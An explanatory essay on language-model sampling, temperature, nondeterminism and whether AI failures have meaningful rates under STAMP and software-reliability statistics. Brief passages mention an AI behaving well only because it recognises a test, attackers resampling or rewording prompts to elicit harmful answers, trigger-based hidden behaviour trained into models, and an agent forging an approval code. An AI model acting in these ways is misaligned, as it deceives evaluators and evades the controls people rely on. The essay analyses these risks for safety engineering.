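# Whether language model sampling randomness gives AI failures meaningful probabilities

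## How language models sample their output, and what a failure rate is

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, usually choosing each piece partly at random. The same model can therefore answer the same request safely once and dangerously the next time. Safety engineers often describe failures by a rate, such as the number per thousand uses or per million hours. But under STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an influential theory of accidents developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, not every failure has a rate. The theory attributes accidents to inadequate control of a system's behaviour as well as to broken components, and it treats a design flaw as a fixed property of the system with no frequency of its own. Language models seem to be a counterexample, because their behaviour varies while their design stays the same. Whether they are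 one depends on how models sample their output and what a failure rate measures.

### From scores to tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is a fixed list of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands long. To extend a text, the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher the logit, the likelier the token as the next piece of this particular text. Logits can be negative and do not sum to anything in particular, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

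p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, divided by T, so a higher temperature makes them more even.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, work through a toy customer-service program with four possible next steps. The logits stay the same in every column and only the temperature changes:

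| Next step | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, one that begins a safe answer and one that begins an unsafe answer, and the unsafe token's logit is 4 below the safe one's. At T = 1, the unsafe token has probability exp(−4) / (1 + exp(−4)), which is 1.8%, or about one draw in 56. At T = 0.5, the gap doubles to 8 and the probability falls to 0.03%, or about one draw in 3,000. T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so at that setting software always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), and the unsafe token never appears. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are the same in all three cases,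 so a figure such as 1.8% describes the model together with its settings.

Lowering the temperature can make unsafe output more likely. If the unsafe token had the higher logit by the same margin, sampling at T = 1 would pick the safe token 1.8% of the time, but greedy decoding would produce the unsafe answer on every run.

Other sampling settings also change the tokens' probabilities. Under top-p sampling, the software keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, and discards the rest before drawing. At T = 1 and p = 0.95, the safe token in the example reaches the threshold alone, so the unsafe token's probability drops from 1.8% to exactly zero.

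After each draw, the new token joins the text and the model computes fresh logits for the longer text, so one draw can change everything after it. This matters most in agents, systems in which software turns the model's output into actions such as database queries or refunds. Hydari and Iqbal describe two database queries that differ by a few tokens and return different sets of customers. People usually want to know how often a whole run fails. That probability is the sum of the probabilities of every token sequence that ends in the failure. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of just 20 tokens, so in practice people run the model many times and count the failures instead of computing the sum.

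The counts do not always change with temperature as they do in the single-token example. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) gave three small models 240 arithmetic problems, once with greedy decoding and four times at each of three higher temperatures. Between greedy decoding and T = 1, accuracy barely changed for Mixtral-8x7B (30.4% to 30.3%) and Qwen2.5-3B (11.7% to 12.1%), but fell from 5.8% to 3.8% for OLMoE-7B. Grover credits the stability of the first two models to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. This explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because only one model in the comparison lacked that training. *GYROval* (2026) recounts a true/false example from Miller in which the expected score rises from 2/3 at T = 1 to 3/4 at T = 0. Whether temperature matters for a given failure therefore needs to be measured case by case.

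Users increasingly cannot set the temperature. Anthropic documents a temperature parameter that runs from 0 to 1 and defaults to 1, but OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the controls removed with Claude Opus 4.7. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's interface returns an error if a request to one of its reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) includes a temperature. Some models still let users set an effort level, which controls how much the model reasons. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the default effort is medium, whereas it was high for Claude Opus 5. An evaluator who reruns old test code that leaves effort unset may therefore be comparing the two models at different effort levels.

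### Seeds, and why temperature zero still varies

Language models normally sample using a pseudorandom generator rather than physical chance. The generator is a deterministic algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long series of numbers that behave for practical purposes like random ones. The sampler gives each token a segment of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, laid end to end in order, and picks the token whose segment contains the next number. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, any number from 0.3 up to 0.6 gives the third token. The same seed produces the same tokens as long as the model, the text, the settings and the arithmetic are also the same.

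*CoRun* (2026), which presents a method for reproducible serving, reports a test of 32 prompts at temperature 0.6 with one fixed seed, run first individually and then in a single batch. The tokens matched exactly for every prompt on all three models, though the outputs were at most eight tokens long. A sampling model is therefore a deterministic function once the seed counts as part of the input. The unsafe token in the earlier example appears for roughly 1.8% of seeds, and it appears every time one of those seeds is used.

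Identical requests can get different answers even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw, and Anthropic's documentation warns of this. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights are public. He got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

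The variation begins with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. The order varies mainly because of batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software picks an order of addition to suit the size of the batch, which rises and falls with traffic. A user's answer can thus depend on how many other people are using the service. A common earlier explanation was that parallel processors finish, and therefore add, in an unpredictable order. Horace He showed that this is not the main cause, since the same matrix multiplication, repeated on the same graphics processor, gives the same bits each time.

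When He substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. The fix made generation slower. A separate timing test took 42 seconds with the better version of the fix and 26 seconds without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the same approach was added to the serving program SGLang. According to *Vosti* (2026), the routines alone are not enough, because the scheduler and the memory cache can also change their inputs. *GYROval* notes that hosted services do not guarantee determinism.

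These disturbances affect only the last bits of the computed probabilities, so they can change the top token only where two candidates are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. Rounding would not make an unsafe token overtake the top token across a gap of 4, although a near-tie earlier in the answer could lead to a different text in which the gap is smaller. Output can also vary without changing whether the model fails. In the experiments of *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature zero wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of each program, and every version was correct. In other settings, scores do change between nominally identical runs. *M-GATE* (2026) cites shifts of a few percentage points, which are largest for reasoning models because an early divergence can grow over a long chain of steps.

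The split of 992 to 8 reflects both the model and the server's load during the test. No random draw produced it, even though it looks like a probability of 0.8%, and a busier or quieter server might give a different figure.

### What a failure rate is

A failure rate is the share of runs, demands or hours in which a defined failure occurs under stated conditions of use. A reactor's emergency shutdown system that fails on one demand in 1,000 has a failure rate of 0.001 per demand. Equipment that works continuously has a rate per hour. For a language model, the natural unit is usually a request or a complete run. Anyone who quotes a failure rate has to specify the failure, the unit and the conditions, because changing any of them can change the rate.

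The most important condition is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs and circumstances that a system encounters in use. If 2% of the questions to a medical chatbot are about drug doses, those questions have probability 0.02 in its profile.

Most failure-rate statistics assume a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same probability of failure each time, such as tosses of one coin. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, a chapter on the statistics behind the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, uses the older example of an urn. Someone draws a ball blindly, notes whether it is white (success) or black (failure), puts it back and stirs. Over many draws, the share of black balls drawn tends towards their share in the urn. Without the replacement and stirring, each draw would alter the odds of the next, so the trials would not form a Bernoulli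 process.

Starting every software run from the same initial state is the equivalent of putting the ball back in the urn. An assistant that carries notes from one conversation into the next may break this condition. The chapter also requires perfect detection of failures. It gives the example of a blind observer who calls out colours at random, so half the reports will be "black" even if every ball in the urn is white. An automatic grader that misjudges harmful answers also distorts the measured failure rate.

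Engineers also distinguish random failures from systematic ones. A random failure happens at an unpredictable time because of a physical process such as wear, as when a relay burns out. A systematic failure happens every time the same circumstances recur, because its cause lies in the design, as when a calendar program mishandles every 29 February. Conventional software fails systematically. In the chapter's terms, a deterministic program is a fixed map from inputs to success or failure, so the only randomness is in which input arrives.

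Sampling complicates that picture. According to the chapter, if a program contains an operation with several possible results, one can treat everything after it as several programs, each with its own probability of running. The chapter cautions that many such operations produce too many branches to analyze in practice. A language model performs one such operation for every token it samples.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a companion chapter on work by the reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and John Rushby, distinguishes aleatory from epistemic probability. Aleatory probability is a property of the situation itself, given a set of possible outcomes. For example, a fair die has a one-in-six chance of showing a four. Epistemic probability describes what an assessor can know from the evidence. For example, an inspector may think it 10% likely that a particular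 die is loaded, even though the die is either loaded or not.

Uncertainty about a sampled output can be aleatory or epistemic, depending on whether the seed is held fixed. Across all seeds, the 1.8% in the earlier example is an aleatory probability. But for a given seed, the unsafe token is either certain or impossible, and 1.8% describes only the uncertainty of someone who doesn't know the seed.

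### Four sources of dangerous behaviour

A dangerous output from a language model can have at least four sources, and the definitions above fit some of them better than others.

- Sampling noise: the draw lands on an unlikely token, as in the 1.8% case. The chance that one given prompt produces the failure when sampled afresh is its per-prompt failure probability.
- Fixed dispositions: the model has a learned tendency, stored in its weights, to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as writing insecure code whenever a particular phrase appears in the request.
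- Distribution shift: the inputs in use differ from those in training or testing, as when a company tests a model in English and its customers write in Zulu.
- Elicitation: somebody makes a deliberate effort to bring the behaviour out, by prompting, tools, further training or repeated attempts. A user who rewords a refused request until the model complies is doing this.

A single incident can have several causes. For example, an attacker who sends the same prompt hundreds of times and keeps the one harmful answer is using sampling noise to elicit it.

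## The case that design flaws have no failure rate

Leveson developed her case against failure rates through work on aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants, well before companies used language models to handle refunds. Her case combines several arguments, which do not all lead to the same conclusion about rates.

### Software as pure design

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, describes software as a machine's design separated from its physical form. Engineers used to build each autopilot as a mechanical or analog device. Now they write the steps an autopilot should take, and a general-purpose computer becomes an autopilot by running them. The computer can still wear out, but the steps have no parts to corrode or crack.

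*Software Never Fails*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, takes the strictest version of this position. It defines a failure as an event in which a component stops doing its job, as when a fan blade snaps. A design error involves no such change. One module of the Mars Climate Orbiter worked in pounds of force while the rest of the spacecraft worked in newtons. The mismatch was there at launch and had not changed when the orbiter reached Mars and burned up. An engineer can count how many fan blades snap per million hours, but the orbiter's mismatch has no such rate because there was no event to count.

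According to Leveson, nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements (the description of what the software should do), not coding errors. She cites Lutz's analysis of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

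A system can therefore cause a loss even when every component works as specified. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The requirements did not mention that the sensors in the landing legs could produce false signals, so the software mistook one for touchdown and shut off the descent engines too early. The software was perfectly reliable if reliability means meeting the requirements.

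STAMP therefore uses the constraint as its basic concept, whereas older accident models used the event. In STAMP, an accident happens when the system fails to enforce a safety constraint. For the lander, one such constraint was that the descent engines had to stay on until touchdown. On this view, the test of a design is whether it enforces the constraint, which has a yes-or-no answer.

### What probabilistic risk assessment leaves out

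In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list the events that could lead to an accident, give each one a probability and combine the probabilities. If an accident requires several failures at once, they usually multiply the probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent. Leveson argues that in real accidents they rarely are. During the gas release at the Bhopal chemical plant in India, the vent scrubber, flare tower, refrigeration unit and water spouts were all out of operation. These failures all stemmed from the same engineering and management decisions. An assessor who treated them as independent would have found the combination too unlikely to consider.

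Entropic Thoughts gives a numerical example. A database has a 20% chance of failing in a given year, of which 4 percentage points come from a software flaw that can fill the disk with log files. The owners add a backup and calculate that both will fail in the same year with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or once in 25 years. But the backup runs the same software and may receive the same commands. If the flaw always strikes both databases together, the backup gives no protection against it, and the probability of both failing is about 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.16² = 6.5%, or once in 15 years.

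Leveson's clearest example is an Air Force system with two relief valves. If the first valve did not open, the operator was supposed to open the second. When the operator commanded the first valve to open, its indicator lights came on even though it was still shut, because they were wired to show only that power had reached the valve. The operator therefore did not open the second valve, and the system exploded. The risk assessment was correct that both valves were unlikely to fail together, but it left out the wiring. Leveson writes that the probability of this design error "was not quantifiable", and that anyone who had found the error should have removed it instead of assigning it a probability.

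Suppose each valve sticks on one demand in 1,000 and the valves fail independently. With correct wiring, an explosion happens only if both stick, which is one demand in a million. With the faulty wiring, the operator never opens the second valve, so one stuck valve causes an explosion, which happens on one demand in 1,000. The wiring fault has no failure rate of its own, but it makes explosions a thousand times more frequent.

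### The Black Hawk assessment

Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), compared two analyses of the UH-60MU, an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter. One was the official safety assessment by Sikorsky, the manufacturer. The official assessors rated "loss of displayed flight state information" as catastrophic but improbable, which counts as medium risk on the standard US military risk matrix, a grid that combines an event's severity with its likelihood. They considered only two protections, redundant hardware and rigorous software development. Leveson objects that redundancy guards against random wear but not against a design error that every copy shares. Rigorous development makes the code match the requirements but does not supply missing requirements.

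The other analysis used STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis method Leveson derived from STAMP. The analysts start from the losses they want to prevent, identify control actions that could lead to them, and ask why a pilot or computer might take those actions. In one unsafe action, the crew does not press the pedals far enough to counter the main rotor's torque. This could happen because the instruments are broken, because they work as intended but show too little in poor visibility, or because the crew is confused about which mode the automation is in.

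STPA produced realistic and "relatively likely" scenarios for every failure that the official assessors had dismissed as improbable. The assessors had also rated the loss of external communications as unlikely, although a communication breakdown between a Black Hawk crew, air controllers and fighter pilots had contributed to a friendly-fire accident in 1994. In a second project, the operators of a new naval vessel relied on the official assessment and ignored the STPA results. Within two months the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine, which sounds to Leveson like one of the scenarios they had ignored.

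Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal. It comes from her own group's projects, and she does not report how often the new scenarios occur in flight. It is good evidence that the official assessment left out important causes, but it does not show how far off its likelihood estimates were.

Even an accurate record of past failures may not apply to the future, because people change how they use a system. In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2013) says that whether software is safe depends on its logic, the hardware it runs on, the state of the system it affects and the environment. A change in any of these can make the old record misleading. The Ariane 4's inertial reference software was safe on that rocket but contributed to the loss of the Ariane 5, which flew a steeper trajectory. Engineers designed the controls on early pacemakers for adults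 who would lie quietly while a doctor programmed the device, but doctors later implanted pacemakers in children.

Leveson suggests replacing likelihoods based on past failures with a ranking of causes by the strength of the controls available against them. The strongest control is a design that eliminates the cause, followed by designs that make the cause rarer, then measures that detect it and limit the damage, and finally training and procedures alone. She accepts that engineers can calculate the effect of redundancy on hardware failures, but says other controls may need engineering judgment.

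### Counters, leap days and Easter eggs

Daniels and Tudor (2022) reach a similar position in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* by arguing against the Bernoulli assumption, that a program has the same probability of failure on every run. Their first example is a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. The counter cannot hold a number above 65,535, so on run 65,536 it returns to zero and the program gives a wrong answer. The probability of failure is zero for the first 65,535 runs and one for the next.

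An annex to the industrial standard IEC 61508 calls for 46,000 failure-free demands before engineers can claim, with 99% confidence, the second-highest of its four safety levels, which allows at most one failure per 1,000 demands. On that count alone, the program with the counter would qualify, even though it is certain to fail about 19,000 runs later.

Their second example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run correctly for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. A later example is the Easter egg, a hidden feature that opens only after an unusual series of inputs. Excel 97 contained a flight simulator that appeared when a user entered a particular range of cells, then clicked one icon while holding down two keys. An attacker can hide a harmful feature in the same way, and the program may work normally for years until someone supplies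 the trigger. Developers can train similar triggers into language models.

Daniels and Tudor also question how testers add up hours. A million copies of a program running for an hour each and one copy running for a million hours give the same total, but the million short runs are no evidence that the program will last two hours. The same doubt applies to using a million short test conversations to predict how an AI agent will behave over several days.

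Statisticians reply that examples like these violate the assumptions of their methods and so do not refute the methods. Daniels and Tudor partly agree, allowing that the Bernoulli assumption may hold for a simple safety interlock with no memory of earlier runs.

Aviation regulators have long avoided giving software a failure rate. The DO-178C standard assigns software to levels, and higher levels require more rigorous development. As Daniels and Tudor quote it, developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Safety assessors therefore cannot use a level as they would use a pump's failure rate. The standard also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of the development process, because its drafters judged that the methods available at the time did not give trustworthy results.

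Daniels and Tudor defend this approach by citing its record. In nearly 30 years, they write, no investigation has attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that failed to meet its requirements after being developed to DO-178C or its predecessor. Where software did contribute to accidents, the requirements were at fault. An Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 partly because the requirements kept its ground spoilers from deploying until both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. The record is impressive, but it is evidence from past frequency, which Daniels and Tudor distrust for individual programs. Such evidence is safer here because it covers a development method used across many aircraft, though it could still mislead if the software or its use changed enough.

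### A language model under STAMP

The blog Entropic Thoughts applies the strict view to language models. The blogger asked one for ten well-known software accidents, and the list included the trading firm Knight Capital twice. The post treats this as a design problem rather than a random failure, because the architecture never guaranteed that the model would follow instructions reliably.

Sampling does not obviously weaken this argument. The weights stay fixed between runs, and the sampler is also part of the design, since people chose to draw tokens at random and set the temperature. Suppose an engineer connected a relief valve to a device that threw dice and kept the valve shut one time in 56. Investigators would not call the resulting explosion a random valve failure, because the valve did what the engineer built it to do. A model that produces an unsafe token on 1.8% of draws is also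 working as designed. The unsafe draw does not change the model, so the model has not gone from working to broken.

Suppose an agent handles refunds under the constraint that it must never pay more than $500 without a manager's approval. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 might cut the probability of the unsafe token from 1.8% to 0.03%, but nothing enforces the constraint at either temperature. Greedy decoding would never choose that token for this prompt, but a different customer's message could make it the most likely one. If the payment software rejects every refund over $500 that lacks a manager's code, the constraint holds for all prompts, temperatures and seeds, provided that the agent cannot obtain or forge the code. Under STAMP, the designer would therefore work on the payment software rather than on measuring the 0.03%.

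Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, apply STAMP to a human controller who supervises a system containing AI. They stress that each AI may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. The causes they list include regulators setting no constraints, or setting vague ones that technology has since overtaken. They also include the controller's mistaken beliefs about the AI. The controller may think that testing has confirmed the AI's goals when the AI behaved well only because it recognised the test, or may not notice that the AI's inputs have changed since training.

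Barrett and colleagues also warn against trusting a good safety record, because regulators may relax a safety rule after a period without accidents that was due to luck. Each sample entry in their tables traces a hazard to an unsafe control action and to a characteristic of the AI, such as situational awareness, and none includes a likelihood. They try STPA on a hypothetical AI agent that watches chat messages for bomb threats for an intelligence agency. They examined only one simple arrangement of controller and AI, did not compare STPA with other methods, and note that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. Although their analysis does not use failure frequencies, they do not try to prove that none exist.

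### No rate, an unknowable rate and an unhelpful rate

People who reject failure rates for software may be making any of three claims:

- No rate: the flaw is a standing fact, so there is no frequency to find.
- Unknowable rate: a frequency exists, but nobody has evidence good enough to establish it.
- Unhelpful rate: somebody could establish the frequency, but it would not improve the decision at hand.

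The claim that there is no failure rate holds for flaws but not for the events they cause. The faulty wiring had no frequency, but in the worked example explosions happened on one demand in 1,000. The leap-day program fails on about one day in 1,461, which anyone who knew of the flaw could work out from the calendar. Daniels and Tudor make the same distinction when they describe defect density as a static property of software and failure rates as the result of software interacting with its environment over time. Likewise, the refund agent always lacks a constraint but only sometimes makes unapproved payments.

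Much of Leveson's evidence supports the claim that the rate is unknowable, rather than that it doesn't exist. She calls likelihood "impossible to predict with any accuracy", and she offers her ranking of controls as a better way to estimate it. Her finding that some Black Hawk scenarios were relatively likely would make no sense if they had no likelihood. Changes in use, like those that affected Ariane and the pacemakers, can make an old figure wrong for a new situation. The lack of recommended prediction methods in DO-178C also supports only the claim that the rate is unknowable, since it was based on the quality of the methods available at the time.

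A failure rate can be known and still be unhelpful, as with the leap-day program. On 28 February 2020, an operator needed to know that the program would fail the next day, not that it fails on one day in 1,461. Leveson's advice to fix a design flaw instead of measuring it generalizes this claim. The advice is persuasive when engineers can find and remove the flaw, as they could with the valve's lights.

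Developers often cannot remove a known flaw from a language model. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, further training may make the advice rarer without ruling it out. A check outside the model works well for refunds that require a manager's code, because software can easily test whether the code is present. It works less well for medical advice, where the check is likely to be another fallible program that misses some bad answers. In Leveson's ranking, such a filter would count as detecting the problem and limiting the damage, whether it missed one dangerous answer in ten or one in a thousand. She allows that a finer ranking could also estimate how thoroughly each control works. For a filter, that estimate would have to include how often it misses dangerous answers.

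## The case that fixed flaws fail at a rate set by their use

A filter with fixed rules misses the same dangerous answers every time, so its miss rate depends on how often those answers come up. Statisticians who study software reliability apply this reasoning to all software. They accept that a flaw is a permanent part of a program, but argue that the program still has a failure rate because the inputs that expose the flaw arrive at unpredictable times.

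### Fixed flaws and random inputs

Some software experts used to argue that reliability figures for programs were meaningless because programs fail systematically. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues reply in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that even when a program fails systematically, it is uncertain which circumstances will make it fail and when they will arise in use, and a failure probability expresses that uncertainty.

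Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA study, that a program in use makes errors at random times because it receives a random stream of inputs from its surroundings and gets some of them wrong. They start from the stricter view that software is either correct or incorrect, and that its reliability is to that extent "meaningless".

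The two sides nearly agreed in 2015 on an engineers' mailing list. Nick Tudor, who later wrote the paper with Daniels, granted that the environment was almost certainly random, but said that the software was not and therefore had no reliability. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, suggested that they speak instead of "the reliability of a (software, environment) pair".

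The urn model can illustrate this if each ball carries an input as well as a colour. Suppose a shop runs a chatbot with greedy decoding, on a server where identical requests always get identical answers. The chatbot gives wrong refund advice whenever a message mentions a gift card, and answers every other message correctly. Someone writes each of the last 1,000 messages on a ball and paints the ball black if the chatbot answered wrongly. Ten messages mentioned gift cards, so ten balls are black. Each ball's colour is fixed, because the same message always gets the same answer. But a ball drawn at random has a 1% chance of being black, so the next customer has a 1% chance of getting wrong advice if customers keep mentioning gift cards at the same rate.

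Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, define the probability of failure on demand as the probability that the program is wrong on an input drawn from a given distribution. In symbols:

p = Σ_x D(x) · F(x)

The operational profile D(x) is the share of demands on which input x arrives. F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 otherwise. F depends only on the program's design and D only on how it is used, so a program can have a failure rate strictly between 0 and 1 even though F(x) is always 0 or 1.

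Ladkin and Littlewood require the program to be deterministic. A model that samples can meet this condition if its server's arithmetic is reproducible, each ball carries a seed as well as a message, and D covers both.

If runs are independent and each fails with the same probability p, the first failure comes on run k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) · p, and the average wait is 1/p runs. For the chatbot, that is 100 messages. After 99 correct answers, the average wait is still 100 more messages, because earlier runs in a Bernoulli process don't affect later ones.

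### What a run of successes can show

A tester who knows nothing about the gift-card flaw can still put a limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random messages all get correct answers is (1 − p)^n. The tester asks how large n must be before that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3.0 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For 99% confidence, the tester needs about 4.6/p runs, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6.

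To show that a program fails on less than 1% of runs, a tester therefore needs about 300 runs without a failure for 95% confidence, or 460 for 99%. To show that it fails less than once in a million runs, the tester needs about 3 million for 95% confidence, or 4.6 million for 99%. "95% confidence" means that a program with a true failure rate of 1% or more would pass the 300-run test at most 5% of the time. Passing does not show that the program has no flaws, since a program that fails once in 1,000 runs would pass the same test 74% of the time.

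Daniels and Tudor write that testers who see a failure must start again. This is true if they repair the program, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. If they leave the program unchanged, they can count the failure and continue. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p takes about 4.7/p runs with one failure allowed, or roughly 470 runs when p is 1%.

The 46,000 demands that Daniels and Tudor's counter program could pass come from Annex D of IEC 61508-7, which uses the same arithmetic. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a tenfold band of failure probabilities. The table compares the annex's figures with the number of failure-free demands that Ladkin and Littlewood give as needed to show only that the probability is below the top of each band.

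| Level | Failure probability per demand | Annex D, clean demands (95% / 99%) | To show p is below the top of the band (95% / 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^−2 to 10^−1 | 300 / 460 | 30 / 46 |
| SIL 2 | 10^−3 to 10^−2 | 3,000 / 4,600 | 300 / 460 |
| SIL 3 | 10^−4 to 10^−3 | 30,000 / 46,000 | 3,000 / 4,600 |
| SIL 4 | 10^−5 to 10^−4 | 300,000 / 460,000 | 30,000 / 46,000 |

The annex's figures are 3/p and 4.6/p for the strictest probability in each band, so they are ten times what an engineer needs just to get into the band. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, criticise the annex for presenting two-sided intervals, since users want to know that p is below one limit, not that it is also above another. The annex gives similar figures, in hours, for equipment that runs continuously. As Daniels and Tudor reproduce them, SIL 1 requires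 3 × 10^6 failure-free hours at 95% confidence but only 4.6 × 10^5 at 99%. This is presumably a misprint, since greater confidence cannot require less testing.

### Sizewell B and the airliner target

The best-known success for this approach is Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which regulators licensed in the early 1990s with a software-based emergency shutdown system. According to Bishop and colleagues, the software was originally supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000 (10^−4), but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure. The reactor also had a second, simpler hardware shutdown system, and a review of the whole plant concluded that 10^−3 would be enough for the software. The regulators accepted this figure based on the development process and extensive analysis of the code. Engineers ran a large set of tests chosen to match real demands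 only after the reactor was licensed, and the results supported 10^−3 with high confidence.

So the tests confirmed a decision that the regulators had already made on other grounds, and they confirmed only the relaxed target. The original target would have taken ten times as many demands without a failure. Even so, people at Sizewell B did measure a failure probability for safety-critical software, and the figure was good enough for its purpose. The Bernoulli assumption was also unusually plausible there. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a reactor may go a year between demands, so one outcome is unlikely to affect the next.

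Sizewell B raised a further question, about what to do with the doubt that remains. At one stage, the experts seemed to reason that they were fairly confident of 10^−4, so they could claim 10^−3 and treat it as certain. Bishop and colleagues worked out when such reasoning is valid. Suppose an expert is confident to degree 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, and will say nothing more. In the worst case, the probability is exactly y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The overall chance of failure on the next demand is then

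y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

With 99% confidence in 10^−4, the worst case comes to about 1%, ten times the 10^−3 the experts wanted to claim. To justify 10^−3 this way, they would have needed about 99.91% confidence in 10^−4. The worst case is pessimistic because it assumes that a program that misses its target fails every time. Test runs without failures make it less pessimistic, because such a program would have failed all of them.

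Airliners have a far stricter target. Aviation rules describe an extremely improbable failure as one with a probability of about 10^−9 or less per hour of flight. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that this target is not absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Showing that a new system meets the target is difficult. By the 3/p rule, an engineer would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for a single copy.

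Butler and Finelli considered a slightly different target, a failure probability of 10^−9 for a ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

Finding and fixing faults along the way doesn't help enough either. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The faults that are easy to find come out first, and the rest cause failures very rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each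 caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which update an observer's prior beliefs with evidence. An observer who starts with no relevant beliefs and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should think it 50% likely to run for another 1,000 without failure, and the same holds for any other length of time. To think it 50% likely to run for a billion more hours without failure, the observer must either watch it do so for a billion hours first or start with strong beliefs about the program, which need their own evidence.

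This limit applies to what engineers can know before a system enters service. The rate can still exist, and a large fleet may eventually reveal it in service. A message in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* estimates that critical computer systems on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 have demonstrated about 10^−8 failures per hour, over hundreds of millions of hours flown with passengers aboard. That fits the 3/p rule, by which 300 million failure-free hours support a rate of 10^−8 at 95% confidence.

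In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini advised designing the wider system so that it does not depend on software whose reliability cannot be proven. Under draft guidance for British nuclear inspectors at the time, no one could claim a failure probability below 10^−4 for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed a lower one had to have a separate safety system.

### Replies to Daniels and Tudor

Daniels and Tudor's 2022 paper drew replies from Littlewood and Strigini and from Ladkin, who also wrote the urn chapter. Littlewood and Strigini say the paper mixes up complaints about misused methods, poorly fitting models, and insufficient evidence.

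They classify the leap-day program as a case of misuse. A program whose behaviour depends on the date has the date as an input, so testers have to sample from all the dates on which people will use it. They call testing it only on consecutive days before the leap day "a textbook mistake". Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, adds that the past and future dates do not overlap, so a clean record on past dates supports no confidence about future ones.

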